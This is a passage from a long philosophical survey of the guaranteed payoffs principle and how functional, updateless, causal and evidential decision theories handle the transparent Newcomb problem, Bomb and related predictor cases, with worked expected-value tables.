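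When an agent can see that the large box is full, the guaranteed payoffs principle compares only the two cells where it is full, so it favors taking both boxes for $1,001,000 over taking one for $1,000,000. FDT and UDT compare the rows, which include the cells where the box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Fiona, an imaginary follower of FDT. When she sees a full box and considers taking both, she imagines a situation in which she would probably be seeing an empty one. In a passage quoted in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such reasoning can give an agent low utility in the world it actually observes.

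The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If the forecast is right with probability *r*, the first row beats the second whenever *r* is above about 50.03%. With a 99% accurate predictor, the violation is also common, because followers of FDT find two full boxes 99 times in 100 and knowingly leave $1,000 behind each time.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing it with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver will take you to the city if you agree to pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, the driver can't make you pay. If you care only about the money, the principle requires you to keep the $1,000. But if you can foresee that you would keep it, you can't honestly promise to pay. If the driver is equally accurate with honest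 and dishonest people, the average loss is $10,990 for people who would pay and $990,000 for people who wouldn't.

The hitchhiker's case has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, yet many people who would take both boxes think that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference comes from how the stories are told, and mention that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones. A defender of the principle can reply as Schwarz did about pride and blackmail: if keeping a promise to your rescuer matters more to you than $1,000, the principle itself requires you to pay. The case counts against the principle only if the hitchhiker doesn't care about such things, and the intuition that such a person should pay is weaker.

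Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Suppose a follower of EDT can choose, before the predictor makes a forecast, whether the large box will be closed or open. They expect about $990,000 if it is closed and $11,000 if it is open, so they would pay up to $979,000 not to see inside. This is awkward for people who want to take one box in the original problem and also keep the guaranteed payoffs principle, but not for followers of CDT, who take both boxes and expect $11,000 in either version.

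### Bomb

Let *e* be the predictor's error rate, and suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing *D* dollars. An agent who finds no bomb in Left takes Left for free. The agent's possible responses to a bomb then compare as follows:

| Response to a bomb in Left | Forecast right (1 − *e*) | Forecast wrong (*e*) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb: $0 | Bomb: −*D* | −*eD* |
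| Take Right | Bomb: −$100 | No bomb: $0 | −$100 × (1 − *e*) |

Taking Left is the better policy if *eD* is less than $100 × (1 − *e*), that is, if *D* is below $100/*e* − $100. MacAskill's predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, so *e* is 10⁻²⁴ and the threshold is about $10²⁶. For someone who counts death as a billion-dollar loss, the risk in the first row has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁵ dollars, and taking Left saves almost exactly $100 on average.

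The verdict depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, FDT recommends Right to anyone who values their life at more than $9,900. For someone who values their life at a billion dollars, FDT recommends Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in ten million cases. An agent who considers death worse than losing any sum of money should always take Right, though Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such agents by assuming that utilities are bounded.

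These sums assume, as before, that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Limiting the forecast to one observation matters because a predictor who shows people an unconditional forecast of what they will do can't be reliable, since some people will do the opposite of whatever they see. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes this point about the transparent Newcomb problem. An agent might resolve to take one box if and only if the million is missing, which would make every forecast of that agent's choice false. This contradiction doesn't arise if the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the million.

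Defenders of FDT think MacAskill's description of Bomb focuses on a case that hardly ever happens. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a commenter called Vaniver, who compares the critics to someone who calls passengers morons for boarding a plane that crashed. We should judge the passengers by what they knew when they boarded. But the comparison can also help the critics, because the agent in Bomb, unlike the passengers, can see the danger and still has time to take the other box.

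### Which part of FDT breaks the principle

FDT differs from CDT both in what it does with observations and in what it lets the agent's choice influence. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two. In their graphs, the act has its own variable, and so does the decision rule that produces it, which is what UDT calls a policy. They call a theory updateful if the agent evaluates acts and conditions on the observation, and updateless if the agent evaluates decision rules and doesn't condition on it. They also sort theories into evidential ones, causal ones and functional ones. An agent following a functional theory intervenes as under a causal theory, but in a model where logical dependence counts as well as physical causation. Together the distinctions give six theories:

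| Theory | What the agent maximizes | Choice with two full boxes | Obeys guaranteed payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT (ordinary EDT) | E(*U* given act, observation) | Both | Yes, apart from acts of probability zero |
| Updateful CDT (ordinary CDT) | E(*U* given do(act), observation) | Both | Yes |
| Updateful FDT | The same, with logical dependence | Both | Yes, if the observation itself settles the state |
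| Updateless EDT | E(*U* given rule) | One | No |
| Updateless CDT | E(*U* given do(rule)) | One | No, if the forecast depends causally on the rule |
| FDT | The same, with logical dependence | One | No |

The column of choices follows MacDermott and colleagues, who conclude that FDT's followers leave the $1,000 because FDT is updateless, and that its unusual notion of causation makes no difference here. Choosing a rule instead of an act isn't enough to violate the principle. The agent must also stop conditioning on what it sees. An agent who picks the best rule but still conditions on seeing a full box will pick a rule of taking both boxes.

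Updateless EDT violates the principle without supposing anything logically impossible. Learning that you follow the rule "leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full" is good evidence that the predictor has filled the large box, and learning that you follow the opposite rule is good evidence that it is empty. Ordinary conditional probabilities are enough to calculate the expected payoffs, which are the ones in the table for the transparent problem. So even if FDT has no content because nobody can explain its counterfactuals, there is still a case against the principle. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and that it avoids the problem of how an agent could learn about logical dependence.

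Updateless CDT breaks the principle when the predictor bases the forecast on the agent's decision rule, since changing the rule would then cause a different forecast. Whether it breaks the principle in a given case can depend on timing. LessWrong's page discusses a predictor who copies the agent by scanning them and runs the copy later. An agent who follows CDT and can commit to a policy before the scan will treat the copy's behaviour as an effect of that commitment, but after the scan they will treat it as fixed. An updateless causal theorist has to decide whether the imagined change of rule happens before or after the scan.

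In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, updateless CDT recommends defecting, because one twin's rule doesn't cause the other's. FDT recommends cooperating, because the twins' choices are logically dependent. Updatelessness makes no difference here, since neither twin has observed anything to condition on.

MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier discussion of updateful FDT. When agents who follow it see a full box, they hold that observation fixed, so they take both boxes. But an agent can become certain of the state without seeing it. Suppose the large box is closed, the predictor is infallible, and the agent is certain that they will take only that box. They can infer that it contains the million. They know the state and both payoffs, so the principle requires them to take both boxes. An agent following updateful FDT would still take only the large box, because they imagine that it would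 be empty if they took both. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss almost the same situation, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Fiona, their FDT agent, is nearly sure the box is full *because* her procedure returns "one box", and she expects that the box would probably be empty if the procedure returned anything else. So logical dependence can break the principle without updatelessness, but only when the agent's certainty rests on knowledge of their own choice.

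Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, makes a similar diagnosis using game theory. A game tree shows every point where chance, a predictor or the agent makes a move. Game theorists usually require a strategy to be the best available from each point onward, including points the agent is unlikely to reach. UDT drops this requirement and requires only that the whole strategy be the best one from the start. The usual requirement reduces to the guaranteed payoffs principle at a point where nothing is unknown and only the agent has yet to move.

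LessWrong's page gives an example that requires no unusual powers of prediction. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose that a theft costs her $20 and revenge would cost her a further $100. Bob always steals from people who would let it go, but only one time in ten from people who would take revenge. Vengeful people then lose $12 on average, compared with $20 for forgiving people, so under UDT Alice should be vengeful. But if Bob does steal from her, and she will never again deal with him or anyone who hears of it, she knows that revenge will cost her $100 and gain her nothing, so under the principle she should let it go.

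### Vaniver's coin bet

Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also answered MacAskill with a case in which nobody makes a mistake and nobody gets hurt. A good predictor offers to bet its $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. If you lose, you can pay or back out. If you win, you can demand your $2, but the predictor will pay only if it predicted that you would have paid had you lost. The bet has no other effect on your life. You call heads, and the coin lands tails.

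You now know that paying will leave you $1 poorer and that backing out will cost you nothing, so the principle requires you to back out. But a predictor who foresees that you will back out will never pay you when you win, so the bet is worth nothing to you. If you are someone who pays, you win $2 half the time and lose $1 half the time, for an average gain of $0.50. Under FDT and UDT, you should therefore pay. Paying is still the better policy with a less reliable predictor, as long as its forecasts are right more than 75% of the time.

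Vaniver's bet is a better argument against the principle than Bomb. An agent who would take Left almost never faces the bomb, so it is hard to tell whether people who approve of Left endorse the act or just doubt that the situation will ever come up. Someone who takes Vaniver's bet has to hand over a dollar half the time, and a critic can't call that loss horrifying. Followers of the principle miss out on a favourable bet only because the predictor knows that they will refuse to pay.

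Defenders of the principle can reply that once the coin has landed tails, the $2 is no longer available. They can also answer as they did about the hitchhiker, since most of us think people should pay their gambling debts for reasons of honesty and reputation that have nothing to do with predictors. This reply doesn't change the arithmetic of the bet, but it may undermine the feeling that one obviously ought to pay. The two sides still disagree about whether gains in the world where the coin landed heads can justify a loss in this one.

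Dai had used a case with the same structure in 2009 to show how UDT works. In Counterfactual Mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega gives you $10,000, provided that you would have paid. Dai wrote this case as a short program that includes both outcomes of the toss and starts the agent with $100. An agent who would pay ends up with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one who would refuse ends up with $100 either way. Followers of UDT pay, but followers of CDT and EDT refuse when Omega asks, even though, as LessWrong's page points out, they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss.

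### Could the agent be the simulation?

The August 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that an agent who takes Left in Bomb fully knows what will happen. It develops the defence, which Bentham's Bulldog later rejected, that for all the agent knows, they are the predictor's simulation. If the agent could tell whether they were the simulation, the simulation and the real person might choose differently, and the subjunctive dependence between them would disappear. A simulation who takes Left doesn't burn, but causes the predictor to leave the box empty, which saves the real person $100.

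The post supports this with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega flips a coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the result. You wake up with no memory of which. You can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so you should take it. The post argues that it makes no sense to ask whether you should take it *if the coin landed tails*, because you don't know how it landed. It claims MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what to do given that there is a bomb. The post treats Counterfactual Mugging as a version of Identical Rooms, since a simulated Omega would tell a simulated you that you had lost the coin flip.

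Even if this is right, it doesn't refute the principle, because the agent is not certain of the state. There may also be little need for FDT. According to LessWrong's page, followers of CDT and EDT can reach UDT's answer to Counterfactual Mugging if they allow that they might be in Omega's simulation. At even odds of being in the simulation, they would be risking $100 for a chance to cause a gain of $10,000.

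The same reasoning works less well in Bomb, because the stakes are the other way round. If you expect to take Right, both you and the simulation would see a bomb, so you are about equally likely to be either one. Taking Left would then give you an even chance of burning to death and an even chance of saving someone $100. If you were already confident of taking Left, the real person would almost certainly find an empty box, so you could infer from seeing a bomb that you are almost certainly the simulation. Uncertainty about which one you are therefore doesn't settle the choice unless you already have some idea of what you will do.

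Dai makes the same point about self-interested simulations as Bentham's Bulldog in a comment on MacAskill's essay. Selfish agents who can't tell whether they are real or simulated should take Right, because their life is at stake if they are real and they have nothing at stake if they are simulated. Dai adds that UDT can't represent this selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai thinks this is acceptable when designing an AI, but a problem for a theory of how humans should choose.

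Commenters on the August 2025 post disagreed about whether FDT recommends Left. One argued that MacAskill had overlooked the predictor's note. An agent might find no note, a note with a forecast of Left, or a note with a forecast of Right, so there are eight possible policies instead of two. Since the agent could do the opposite of the forecast in a note, a reliable predictor could rarely leave a truthful one, and FDT would usually recommend Right to an agent who found a note. Another commenter replied that the recommendation depends on what the predictor forecast. If it was the agent's response to that very note, the agent should take Left to influence the forecast.

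The post's argument also depends on how the predictor works. One commenter suggested a version in which the predictor deduces the agent's choice by analysing their brain, without simulating anybody. The choice and the forecast still depend on the same function, so FDT still seems to recommend Left. But the agent no longer has any particular reason to suspect that they are a simulation.

A defender who commented on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* gave an answer that would also cover this version: seeing something happen doesn't guarantee that it is happening, because a predictor can work out how an algorithm would respond to a scene that never takes place. Someone who would take both boxes and "sees" two full ones may exist only as a step in the predictor's reasoning. Another commenter found this incoherent, because if something is happening to me, it is real. The defender's answer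 works only if working out how a person would react is enough to create a point of view from which the scene is seen. Someone who denies that can be sure they are real as soon as they see the bomb, and under FDT they should still take Left.

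## What it means to be certain of every outcome

The guaranteed payoffs principle applies only to agents who are certain of every outcome. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey supposed that someone who "has no doubts about anything" would always do what they thought would lead to the most good. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells cite Ramsey in *Why Take Both Boxes?* when they say that decision theory is easy if the agent knows what every option would yield. But an agent can be certain of an outcome in more than one way, and which theories obey the principle depends on which way is meant.

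MacAskill's official wording requires certainty about the state of nature, but when *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* applies the principle to Bomb, it describes the agent only as "certain in the outcome that her actions would bring about". The difference hardly matters in Bomb, because the agent can see the bomb, but it matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is never wrong.

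### The infallible predictor

Suppose the opaque box is closed, the predictor is infallible, and the agent is certain of this. Two of the four cells in the usual table can then never come about:

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| Take both boxes | Impossible | $1,000 |

The agent is certain that they will get $1,000,000 if they take one box and $1,000 if they take both. This is act-conditional certainty, which means that for each act, the agent is certain what the outcome will be given that they do it. But they don't have state certainty, because they can't tell which state they are in until they decide.

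A version of the principle that needed only act-conditional certainty would require one-boxing here. EDT always obeys this version, since an act's evidential value is the utility of the one outcome that has probability 1 given the act. CDT does not obey it. If the agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely, the causal value of one-boxing is $500,000 and that of two-boxing is $501,000. The second figure includes half of the $1,001,000 in the "impossible" cell, even though the agent is certain that they will never receive that sum. CDT includes it because the forecast is already fixed, and two-boxing would bring $1,001,000 if the forecast were one-boxing.

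Under state certainty, by contrast, both evidential and causal decision theory obey the principle. Schwarz, following the philosopher David Lewis, makes the general point using "dependency hypotheses", which are full accounts of what each option would bring about. Given any one such hypothesis, evidential and causal expected utility are plausibly equal, so the two theories can disagree only when the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true.

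The act-conditional version is stronger as long as the agent gives every act some positive probability. As the proof for EDT showed, an agent who is certain of the state remains certain of it given any such act, and so is certain of each act's outcome. These are the outcomes in that state's column, so both versions require the same choice. The act-conditional version also applies in some cases where the agent doesn't know the state, as with the infallible predictor, and there it conflicts with CDT. It is therefore a poor neutral test of decision theories. MacAskill doesn't need it, since FDT already violates the weaker version.

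Whether one sees a difference between the versions depends on what one allows as a state. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, draw up Newcomb's problem in a second way:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent who is certain that the predictor is infallible is certain of being in the left-hand column. If "the predictor is right" were a state of nature, the principle as MacAskill words it would require one-boxing, so CDT would violate it. But states have to be causally independent of acts, and whether the predictor is right depends causally on what the agent does. If the predictor has forecast one-boxing, taking one box makes the forecast right and taking both would make it wrong. Someone who required only *probabilistic* independence could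 accept this table, because the predictor is equally likely to be right whatever the agent does.

Schmidtz and Wright would take one box if all they knew was how well people had done on average. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. If the opaque box became transparent, they would take both, because average payoffs would no longer be relevant. In their view, seeing inside changes only the agent's confidence that the contents don't depend on the choice.

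### "Will" and "would"

Lewis connected the dispute over Newcomb's problem with two kinds of conditional sentence. One-boxers are persuaded by indicatives, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are persuaded by counterfactuals, such as "if I took only one box I would be poorer by a thousand". Act-conditional certainty is certainty about the indicatives, but CDT compares acts using the counterfactuals.

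With an infallible predictor, someone about to take one box can consistently be sure that they will get $1,000 if they take both, and accept that they would get $1,001,000 if they took both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed an early version of CDT, interpreted the second, counterfactual claim in a way that allows this. When they suppose that the agent acts differently, they hold the past fixed, even if a predictor who is in fact always right would then have been wrong.

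*Two-boxing is irrational* expresses doubt that English counterfactuals always work this way. For example, if someone is known to insist on eight hours' sleep, it is natural to say that if they had got up at six instead of eight, they would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. But the paper argues that however Gibbard and Harper interpret their conditionals, those conditionals cannot justify taking both boxes.

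The argument assumes that a goal described with "would" can justify an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces a goal that can be described without that word. For example, a businessperson might care only about making more money than a rival would have made in their place. They can make $900,000 easily, $2 million through honest effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and they believe the rival would have made $1 million. This gives them the goal of making more than $1 million, which rules out the $900,000 option but gives them no reason to prefer one of the other two over the other.

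Someone who has decided to take both boxes in the closed-box problem aims to get more than they would have got from one box. They now believe that the opaque box is empty, so the corresponding plain goal is to get more than nothing. Yet they can't deny that they will get more than nothing if they take one box. Before they decided, the probability of a million given one-boxing was very high. If they are now certain that they won't one-box, that probability is undefined rather than lower. The plain goal therefore gives them no reason to take both boxes.

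A two-boxer can reject the assumption, since it is fairly natural to describe choosing well as doing better than one otherwise would. But even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't undermine the guaranteed payoffs principle. An agent who sees two full boxes, and who thinks they might take either option, can simply aim to leave with more than $1,000,000. They will succeed if they take both boxes and fail if they take one.

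Some people think it matters whether the predictor is infallible or merely very good. Nozick defended taking one box when the predictor is infallible and both boxes otherwise. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that this view is irrational and the product of a well-known cognitive illusion.

The expected values support that conclusion. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, the expected value of one-boxing under EDT exceeds that of two-boxing by $2,000,000 · *r* − $1,001,000. Raising *r* from 0.999999 to 1 increases this difference by only $2. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every *r*. The last step to infallibility is therefore unimportant under either theory. But the act-conditional version of the principle applies when *r* is exactly 1 and not when it is 0.999999. Anyone who used it to justify one-boxing in the infallible case alone would have to give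 up an option that EDT rates nearly $1,000,000 better, because of a one-in-a-million chance of error. It is more natural to accept EDT's reasoning in both cases or in neither.

### Certainty that depends on what you expect to do

An agent can know which act is best without knowing what any act would pay. In the closed-box problem, two-boxers are sure that taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more, whatever is inside. Spencer and Wells think such knowledge ought to guide choice, but only if it is stable, meaning the agent would still have it on the supposition that they choose the act they know to be best.

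An example with four boxes in a row illustrates the need for stability. The two in the middle are transparent and hold $9 each. One of the outside boxes holds $10 and the other is empty. If a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take either box on the left, the $10 is in the outside-right box. If it forecast either box on the right, the $10 is in the outside-left box. The agent expects to take the middle-left box, so she believes, correctly, that the $10 is in the outside-right box. If the predictor is reliable enough, she knows it.

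If she switched to the outside-right box, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left that box empty. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should take one of the boxes with $9, even though she knows another box holds more.

This example is also a problem for the guaranteed payoffs principle. Suppose the predictor is infallible and the agent is *certain* she will take the middle-left box. She can then be certain where the $10 is, so the principle as MacAskill states it requires her to take the outside-right box. But Spencer and Wells's reason for staying in the middle still seems to apply, because her certainty about the $10 depends on a prediction that she will take the middle-left box, which she would not be doing if she switched.

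A defender could avoid this result by requiring that the agent remain certain whichever available act they suppose they do. Critics of FDT could accept this change without weakening their objection. In Bomb and in the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent knows what is in the boxes from looking into them, not from a belief about what they are about to do. If they treat what they see as conclusive, they remain certain of the contents whichever act they suppose, so FDT would violate the amended principle too.

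### Knowledge instead of certainty

Outside philosophy, people rarely claim to be certain in the sense of assigning probability 1, but they often claim to know things. Spencer (2021), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, defends the principle that if you know you will choose an option, and know it is better than all your other options, then you may choose it. This principle is less demanding than guaranteed payoffs, since it only permits the act and applies only to an act you know you will do.

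Spencer used the principle to argue against a decision rule called MaxRat. J. Dmitri Gallow, who defends the rule in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, explains the objection with the case of Amelia, who must choose between envelopes *a* and *b*. Her fairy godfather put $1 in *a* if he predicted that she would choose *a*, or $2 in *b* if he predicted that she would choose *b*. She is certain that he predicted correctly. MaxRat compares how much better each envelope would look than the other if she chose it. The margins are $1 for *a* and $2 for *b*, so MaxRat requires *b*, whatever she expects to do. But if Amelia knows that she will take *a*, she also knows that *a* holds $1 and *b* holds nothing, so Spencer's principle permits her to take *a*, which MaxRat forbids.

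Gallow accepts all this and replies that orthodox CDT breaks the same principle. Casey must choose between envelopes *c* and *d*. If his fairy godmother predicted *c*, she put $1 in *c* and nothing in *d*. If she predicted *d*, she put a larger sum in *d* and nothing in *c*. Casey is certain that she predicted correctly. He knows that he will take *c*, but is not quite certain of it. Let his confidence be 99% and the larger sum $100:

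| | Predicted *c* (99%) | Predicted *d* (1%) | Causal expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take *c* | $1 | $0 | $0.99 |
| Take *d* | $0 | $100 | $1.00 |

Casey knows that he will take *c* and that the prediction was correct, so he can deduce that *c* holds $1 and *d* holds nothing. He therefore knows that *c* is better, but CDT ranks *d* one cent higher and so requires him to take it.

EDT recommends *d*, valuing it at $100 and *c* at $1, because the prediction is sure to match the choice. FDT also recommends *d*, assuming that the godmother's prediction depends on Casey's decision procedure. So if the guaranteed payoffs principle applied to everyone who knows the state and the payoffs, CDT, EDT and FDT would all violate it, and it could not be an objection to FDT in particular.

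Gallow thinks Casey can know what he will choose before choosing it, since a firm intention, together with a record of acting on such intentions, is good evidence about what one will do. It is natural to object that he can't know this, but if the objection succeeds, it protects MaxRat as well, because Amelia couldn't know what she would choose either. Gallow gives the same answer to philosophers who think you know something only if it is rational to act on it.

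Another response is that knowledge requires certainty. If Casey is certain that he will take *c*, then *c* has a causal value of $1 and *d* has a causal value of $0, so CDT recommends *c*. Gallow grants this, but adds that Amelia's certainty would then make it hard to apply MaxRat to her. MaxRat requires her probabilities conditional on taking *b*, which may be undefined if she gives *b* a probability of zero.

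Spencer also suggests, in a footnote, that you can't know one option is better than another if the other has the higher expected value. If so, Casey lacks the knowledge. Gallow answers with an analogy about heights. Suppose you know that Grant is six feet tall and are 99% sure that Emilia is five feet tall, but there is a 1% chance that a growth ray has made her 200 feet tall. Her expected height is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 6.95 feet, which is more than Grant's. If nobody has zapped her and your evidence is good enough, you can still know that Grant is taller. I see no more reason to deny that Casey has his knowledge.

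Spencer does give up the slightly stronger principle that you may choose whatever you know to be best, whether or not you know what you will choose. Gallow uses the case of Imogen. If her fairy godfather predicted that she would take envelope *i*, he put $10 in *j* and nothing in *i*. If he predicted *j*, he put $2 in *i* and $1 in *j*. Spencer's theory of choice requires her to take *j*, because someone who takes *j* gets $1 and someone who takes *i* gets nothing. But if Imogen knows that she will take *j*, she knows that *i* holds twice as much. Gallow thinks that anyone who can accept this result should also be able to give up the weaker principle, which applies only when you know what you will choose.

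Some philosophers would tie knowledge to certainty by changing the probabilities used to calculate expected value. *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, by Fassio and Gao, discusses a view on which every proposition the agent knows has probability 1. On this view, Casey's knowledge is enough to decide in favour of *c*, and a principle about knowledge is again a principle about certainty.

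Fassio and Gao think that the view lacks a good rationale, and one of their examples shows a problem with basing the principle on knowledge. Grace is searching the dining room for her keys. She looks straight at them on an otherwise empty table but forms no belief that they are there. She doesn't know where they are, so the view implies that it is rational for her to keep searching. If we replace the keys with a bomb, an agent could look straight at it, form no belief that it is there, and choose the Left box without violating a principle based on knowledge.

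### Being nearly certain

Many Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them in light of evidence, hold that nobody should give probability 1 to an empirical claim. If they are right, no actual agent meets the principle's conditions. MacAskill anticipates this objection and answers that its force depends on what counts as evidence, because any proposition in an agent's evidence has probability 1 for that agent. In ordinary updating, an agent who conditions on an observation becomes certain of it.

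The answer depends on the claim that the bomb itself is part of the agent's evidence. On a more cautious view, the evidence is only that there seems to be a bomb in the box, so the agent could be hallucinating or looking at a convincing fake. MacAskill can still stipulate a case in which the agent is certain and ask what FDT recommends there. But a critic who thinks such certainty is never rational may put little weight on intuitions about the case.

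MacAskill also answers that a similar principle could use near-certainty instead of certainty. The simplest such principle would tell an agent to choose an act if they are nearly certain that it is better. This is false, as Gallow's example of insurance shows. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that your $300,000 house will burn down this year, and a policy costs $200. You are 99.9% sure that you would be better off without the policy. But going uninsured costs you $300 on average, so you should buy the policy. Casey is likewise 99% sure that *c* is the better envelope.

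A sound principle must account for how much the agent would lose by being wrong. In Bomb, let *p* be the probability that the bomb is there, and suppose the agent counts death as a loss of $10 million. Taking Left then has an expected cost of $10,000,000 · *p*, while taking Right costs $100, so Right is better unless *p* is below 1 in 100,000. The agent doesn't need to be anywhere near certain that the bomb is there, since even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, taking Left would cost them $10,000 on average. Insurance differs because the unlikely possibility there is the disaster, whereas in Bomb it is that the box is safe, in which case an agent who takes Right loses only $100.

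For CDT, *p* is the agent's unconditional probability that there is a bomb. For EDT, it is the probability that there is a bomb *given that they take Left*, which can be very different. An agent who is nearly certain of the bomb, unlike one who is completely certain, may not remain so on the supposition that they take Left. The probability of no bomb given Left can be as high as the probability of no bomb divided by the probability of Left, and this ratio may be large if the agent is unlikely to take Left.

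In MacAskill's version of Bomb, the possibility of misperceiving the box reverses EDT's advice. Suppose that one person in a billion who looks into an empty box mistakenly sees a bomb and a note, while the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Among people who would take Left on seeing a bomb, imaginary bombs are then about 10¹⁵ times as common as real ones. Given that the agent takes Left, the probability of a real bomb is therefore about 10⁻¹⁵, far below the threshold of 1 in 100,000 for taking Right, so EDT recommends Left. EDT would recommend Right only if people made such mistakes less than about once in ten billion billion cases. CDT still recommends Right to an agent who thinks they might well take either box, since such an agent should be almost certain that the bomb they see is real.

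A critic of FDT can repair the case by supposing that the predictor errs once in a million cases. Under FDT, someone who counts death as a loss of $10 million should still take Left, because the risk of death costs $10 on average and taking Left saves nearly $100. But real bombs are now 1,000 times as common as imaginary ones, even among people who take Left, and CDT and EDT both recommend Right to an undecided agent. FDT's advice therefore also conflicts with a principle about near-certainty, though MacAskill's predictor is too accurate to show this.

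### Acts that could not happen

A perfect predictor would not help the critic either. In comments on a draft of MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski argued that a case like Bomb needs either some uncertainty at the outset, such as the predictor's failure rate, or an act that is logically impossible.

If the predictor is perfect and there is a bomb in Left, the predictor forecast Right, and the agent will take Right. Supposing that the agent takes Left therefore contradicts the story, and the theories handle this contradiction differently. Under CDT, the agent keeps the bomb in place and supposes that the predictor made a mistake. Under FDT, the agent keeps the predictor perfect and supposes that there is no bomb. Under EDT, the agent has no ordinary conditional probability to use, because taking Left has probability zero. Anyone who says that Left is certain to bring death is therefore already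 assuming CDT's way of handling the contradiction.

If the predictor is fallible, both acts are possible, and the agent can be certain of the bomb without contradiction. But the failure rate then gives a probability that applied before the agent looked, and Demski and the principle's defenders disagree about whether that probability is still relevant afterward.

The initial uncertainty can arise even if the predictor is infallible. In Vaniver's bet on a coin, for example, neither paying nor backing out would contradict anything the loser of the toss has seen.

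Demski also objects that full certainty would include certainty about one's own act, which would leave nothing to decide. But the principle requires certainty only about the state of nature, which doesn't include the agent's own act, so an agent can be certain of the state while still deciding what to do.

### Spencer's Guaranteed Principle

Spencer uses a different principle with a similar name, the Guaranteed Principle, in *An argument against causal decision theory*. In Spencer's terms, a decision "guarantees" a sum if the agent knows that some particular option in it would yield that sum, and "forces" a sum if the agent knows that every option would. Under the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum.

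MacAskill's principle ranks the acts within one decision and requires the agent to know the payoff of each. Spencer's principle ranks whole decisions, and it can apply even if the agent knows the payoff of only one option in the better decision. Spencer bases it on the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. If you would be glad to receive $40, you should be at least as glad to have a choice between the $40 and something else, since you can always take the $40.

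Spencer applies the principle to a choice between two rooms. In Room 1, the agent gets $35. In Room 2, the agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater put the whole $100 in B if it forecast that the agent would take A, in A if it forecast B, and $50 in each box if it forecast the envelope. The agent can guarantee $40 in Room 2 and is certain to get only $35 in Room 1, so the Guaranteed Principle requires the agent to prefer Room 2.

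An agent who knows they follow CDT prefers Room 1. The causal values of A and B add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more, and so CDT never recommends the $40 envelope. The agent therefore knows that in Room 2 they would take a box, which would probably be empty. If the Frustrater is almost perfectly reliable, Room 2 is worth close to nothing to them. Spencer also gives a less extreme example in which Room 2 is worth $26, still less than the $35 in Room 1.

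A causal decision theorist might try to choose a whole plan at the start, such as entering Room 2 and taking A. At least one such plan is worth $50 or more under CDT, so the agent would prefer Room 2 after all. Spencer replies that nobody can choose a later act in advance, so at the door the agent can choose only which room to enter.

Spencer faults the agent's disposition to pick a box in Room 2, not the choice of Room 1, which is sensible for someone who expects to pick an empty box. A perfectly rational agent would not need to protect themselves from their own later choices. The Guaranteed Principle applies only to agents who expect to choose rationally.

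CDT can therefore violate Spencer's principle while satisfying MacAskill's. Inside Room 2, the agent doesn't know what the boxes hold, so guaranteed payoffs doesn't require taking the envelope. At the door, the two principles can support choosing different rooms. If the Frustrater is infallible and the agent is certain that they would take a box in Room 2, they are certain that Room 1 would bring $35 and Room 2 nothing, so the best outcome known to them is in Room 1.

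## How the principle relates to dominance and the sure-thing principle

When an agent knows which state obtains, the guaranteed payoffs principle forbids the same acts as dominance, the principle that one should not choose an act that does worse than another in some state and better in none. Two-boxers have relied on dominance since Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers deny that it applies there. Some one-boxers, including followers of EDT, still accept guaranteed payoffs. Their opponents can argue that this position is unstable, because guaranteed payoffs and Savage's sure-thing principle together imply that one should take both boxes even when the opaque box is closed.

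### Dominance

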